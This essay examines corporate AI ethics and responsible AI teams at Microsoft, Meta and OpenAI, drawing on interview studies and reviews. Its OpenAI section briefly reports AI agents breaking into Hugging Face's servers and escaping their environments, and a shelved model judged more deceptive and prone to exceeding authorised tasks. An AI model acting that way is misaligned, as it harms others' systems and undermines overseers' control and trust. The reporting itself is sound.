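*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, guessed that the 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft, many of them part time, amounted to about 300 full-time jobs. Another organisation had estimated that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. On these rough figures, responsible AI made up at most about 4% of the company's AI workforce.

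The group also objected that Microsoft was counting too many kinds of work. One of its two main examples is wrong. It attributed research on "accelerating scientific discovery" to the responsible AI team, but Microsoft uses that phrase in its report for projects by outside academics to whom it gives access to AI models. The other example is better, because the report's section on responsible AI research includes a study of when code suggestions most help programmers, which does sound more like ordinary product research.

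The headcount is harder to follow after 2023. The governance sections of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* and *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describe how the staff is organized but don't give a total. According to the reports, product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. Sensitive Uses cases rose from 300 in 2023 to more than 450 in the twelve months to June 2026.

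These reviews are the strongest part of Microsoft's defence. A product team first works out what could go wrong, measures how often it happens and adds safeguards. Experts then examine the results and can impose further requirements before launch, whereas the ethics and society team could only recommend a name filter. For high-impact products, the process can also start early in development. The team building Copilot for Security, an assistant for security analysts, submitted it for a Sensitive Uses review at that stage.

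But 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day, and Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't say how many people conduct them or how many launches they have delayed or refused. Without those figures, a rise in cases might mean closer supervision or just more products. Microsoft has also begun to sort cases automatically. Employees answer a few factual questions, and a system sends them the relevant requirements. As at Meta, the sorting depends on how a product team describes its own work, so it needs quality controls, which Microsoft says it has added.

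More basically, a headcount doesn't show what each person has the time and authority to do. At the end of 2023, Microsoft had over 140 Responsible AI Champions, employees who advise colleagues in their own part of the company on the rules. Senior leaders choose them from their own organisations, so a champion who objects to a launch may be objecting to the plans of the person who appointed them. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft's embedded ethics was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. Microsoft still has a central office that writes policy and runs reviews, but it closed the team that worked directly with designers.

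The total number of staff also doesn't show which questions they work on. Microsoft could double the number of people who test for violent images and still employ no one to ask who loses money when a product works as intended.

Bing Image Creator appears again in the 2026 report, now with MAI-Image-2, a model built by Microsoft. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks for this model and its predecessor, and they seem to have taken them seriously. When they tested the earlier model, they found that a prompt about people jumping on a trampoline could produce images of children even though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. They tightened the filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. Microsoft's 2025 report also lists a tool that customers can use to check images for material protected by copyright. But a new picture in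 a living artist's style may contain no protected material, and the key risks do not include this kind of imitation, which the ethics and society team had identified as a danger in the same product four years earlier.

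## What studies of ethics staff say about why their teams are easily cut

Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed their teams under different pressures, but ethics staff across the industry describe the same few weaknesses in their teams. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews about these weaknesses with 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams.

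The researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, listed 85 people to approach, and asked participants to suggest others. They contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The 25 who took part may not be typical, since people with the most to report may have been the least free to talk and people with a grievance may have been more willing than most. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, which gives a limited view of how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

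### Policies without results

Ali and colleagues use the idea of decoupling to explain what they heard. In organisational sociology, decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does or achieves. A company may publish a fairness policy that its engineers ignore. Or the engineers may run every test the policy requires and then release the product they would have released anyway. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second kind of gap, between practice and results, because the results are hard to measure and because outsiders now tend to treat a policy that nobody follows as a moral failure.

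Decoupling can happen without cynicism. Most participants found engineers and product managers agreeable, and some were surprised by how warmly colleagues received them. But participants lacked support from leaders in the form of money, staff and the authority to insist on changes.

An ethics team is easy to cut if its work rarely changes a product, because the company can ship the same products on the same dates without it. The company can also keep its published principles, which cost almost nothing.

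### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

The biggest obstacle was that companies put launches first. Product managers control the time and money that a fairness evaluation needs, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Sam (Ali and colleagues changed all names), who had worked at a large technology company, faced pressure rather than hostility from teams whose attitude was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said no vice president would back an ethics team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

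An ethics team in this position depends on other teams' resources. When budgets tighten, product teams have less time to spare, so the ethics team has fewer results to show just as managers start looking for savings.

This is made worse because results are hard to measure. Companies focus on a few main targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and tend to evaluate employees on how much they contribute to those targets. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unrestricted than by restricting it. He could not remember seeing any evidence that concrete while he was there. Krieger's team at Meta faced the same demand for proof. Even willing engineers asked one participant whether a model had to reach 80% or 85% on a fairness test, and such questions often had no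 clear answer.

Frequent reorganisations also weaken ethics teams, though less visibly. James had three bosses in three months. Staff without formal power rely on knowing which manager will listen. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out whether "a certain personality on the team" had unusual influence before he presented his results. After a reorganisation, ethics staff lose these contacts and must build relationships with new people. Microsoft's ethics and society team went through a reorganisation shortly before it closed.

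Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but a team that product managers haven't heard of will have few defenders when the company decides what to cut.

### How staff without authority win changes

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines what such staff can still achieve. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews, and one said the work of such teams "can be wiped out overnight". The answers were probably gloomier than they would have been two years earlier, but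 the interviews also took place while budgets were tightening.

Participants had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem delays nothing, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature that the product team wants to sell. One applied scientist recalled being told three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, which makes this one of the clearest cases of decoupling in the interviews.

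Ethics staff could still persuade product teams to make changes, most effectively by arguing that a law required them or soon would. One participant explained that if a single lawyer says so, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Staff also presented ethical problems as product defects, since a chatbot that makes things up is unreliable as well as potentially harmful. During a public scandal or an election, companies briefly gave ethics staff far more say, and some of them used it to start work that continued after the emergency.

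Ethics staff often got only part of what they asked for. In one case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Proposals that don't fit one of the three arguments tend to fail. A manager said that if a fairness problem carries no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Small groups of users also lose out. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because there was too little of it to affect the product team's main goals.

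The same arguments probably influence which staff a company keeps. Managers can easily justify keeping someone who handles a legal requirement, but they may not see the need for someone who works on questions no law covers until there is a scandal. Some participants had already seen their teams move towards compliance, which left less time for work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control.

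### Practices spread while teams stay insecure

Two sets of about 25 interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence. It reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, including the one by Ali and colleagues, all published between 2019 and August 2025.

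More than 120 of the 161 report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in the earliest studies and in those from 2025. Staff describe understaffed teams, deadlines that allow only a superficial check for bias, and leaders who resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

But the same review describes considerable progress. In the earlier studies, engineers who tested for bias at all usually did so after a public incident or because one colleague cared about it. Studies since 2023 have found dedicated jobs, established procedures for fairness testing and more standardised documentation. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

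Both findings can be true because a practice can survive without the people who introduced it. Once engineers have built a fairness test into the software that evaluates every new model, it keeps running even if the people who wrote it leave. Many of the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were aiming for this. They would develop a measure for one product, show that it was useful, and then add it to company-wide tools so that they no longer had to advise each team in person. But this success makes the staff look less necessary, because a manager who sees fairness scores appear automatically beside the business figures may well question whether the company still needs an ethics team.

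Somebody has to understand the scores that automatic fairness tests produce. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to justify their model. Automatic tests also look only for harms that someone has already thought of, and new products keep creating others.

The evidence on job security is thinner than the figure of 120 might suggest. Deng and colleagues write that design, user-facing and policy roles in responsible AI are "often fragile and lack job security", but they cite only three studies for this, one of them by Ali and colleagues. Those roles would describe most of Microsoft's ethics and society team. Low priority and job insecurity are related, but a company can underfund a team for years without closing it.

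The review is also limited by the studies it covers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two were controlled experiments. Small studies that recruit similar people can share the same bias, so the 120 papers can't be counted as independent confirmations. The comparison over time is weakened too, because the later studies mostly had different participants. A researcher named Vaast avoided this problem by going back in 2023 to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't establish that ethics staff gained any authority.

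Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has closed an ethics team and defended the decision. Their advice on how companies should organise ethics work therefore calls for some caution. There is less reason to doubt their finding that the work is a low priority, because it is unflattering to the industry.

### Central teams or shared responsibility

Meta and Microsoft argued that ethics work belonged closer to the people who build the products. Critics argue that closing a central team removes the only people free to object. The studies contain evidence for both views.

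The first argument for spreading ethics work across a company is the number of products to review. Siva, a director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had never consulted his company's fairness team and said a small team could not keep auditing every product. His judgment is open to question, because he also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced in his part of the company, which academics have repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. But his point about small teams holds for Meta, where two dozen people could not have examined everything the company released.

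Deng and colleagues also conclude that responsible AI work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews, model evaluations and launch approvals, because teams under pressure drop optional work first. Ahlawat and colleagues found the same at the companies with the most developed practices. One participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to use a voluntary review. The review later became compulsory with support from leaders, and teams came to accept it as "just another thing that teams have to go through", alongside privacy and security checks.

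The main argument for a central team is that product employees' incentives discourage ethics work. An employee who spends a month on a fairness evaluation falls a month behind on the targets that decide promotions. Some of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that product teams had settled ethical questions without consulting them, and that they sometimes had to redo the work. One estimated that when specialists aren't involved, product teams will choose a superficial fix "9 times out of 10". Ethics staff have an obvious interest in concluding that companies need them.

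In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that Google weakened ethical oversight by spreading it across engineering, policy, legal, product and research units. Frimpong treats this as an example of "ethics suppression", in which oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. The paper is a single-author study based only on public documents, so it can't establish how Google actually made decisions.

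Central teams are also not free to object, because their staff still work for the same executives as everyone else. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with "no protections in place for me". Sam said it was risky to call loudly for more caution.

None of these studies compares a company's products before and after it closed a central team. Such a comparison could settle much of the dispute, especially if it included how many launches reviewers had changed or delayed. The two sides seem to be talking about different jobs. Product teams can run known tests, and probably should, because no central group could run them all. It's much harder to ask someone whose promotion depends on a launch to look for a new kind of harm or argue against building the product. Deng and colleagues recommend making the work part of everyday development,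 but they also want dedicated staff, clear authority over decisions and a way to raise concerns with more senior people.

### OpenAI since 2024

Researchers have barely studied the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI as one of the gaps in the research, and recent events at the company only partly fit the pattern.

In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In February 2026 it also broke up its mission alignment team and moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created that team to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, a broader and vaguer job than safety research, though news reports linked the two closures. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI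 just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, wrote that OpenAI was integrating safety and mission work across its research and product groups. Meta and Microsoft had said similar things about their own closures.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak replied that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI itself had brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform,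 in July. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The researchers may have lost their jobs for doing the work OpenAI employed them to do, but if they were dismissed for breaching confidentiality, the case reveals little about how secure safety staff's jobs are. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could happen whichever account is true.

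There is evidence on the other side from less than two weeks earlier, when Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

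None of the ethics staff quoted in the interview studies described a victory this large. OpenAI had already broken up two specialist teams when it happened, which supports the view that a firm standard for release can matter more than a separate group. But the case also suits the arguments that Ahlawat and colleagues found most persuasive, because a model that deceives its users is a defective product, and OpenAI had just been through a crisis over agents that left the environments it had put them in. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that worked perfectly but put many people out of work.

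### Whether the law protects the work

Regulation is the argument for ethics work that executives find hardest to dismiss. Deng and colleagues found that staff often use it to win support, and that even the prospect of a law can lead companies to write policies and create jobs. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work seriously, particularly if it came with fines. Some worried about crude rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

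The few studies that Deng and colleagues found of regulated industries (finance, recruitment and healthcare) are less encouraging, however. They suggest that companies often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance" and compare it with American employers' response to anti-discrimination law, another case of decoupling. Those employers had a legal incentive to set up procedures, because courts accepted them as evidence of good faith even where the treatment of workers had not changed.

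Recent state laws place requirements on AI companies, but those described here do not include employing an ethics or safety team. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

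They should still make some staff harder to cut, because somebody has to write the framework, investigate incidents and answer the auditors' questions. They also provide the whistleblower protection that Dave said he lacked. But they will mainly help people who work on severe dangers from advanced models, and will do much less for anyone studying how a photo preview treats Black men.

Deng and colleagues want regulators to go further by encouraging or requiring dedicated roles, training and internal review. Without that, a company can meet its obligations with any mix of people and software it likes. Meta, for example, had a legal duty to review products for privacy but still dismissed reviewers and automated much of their work.
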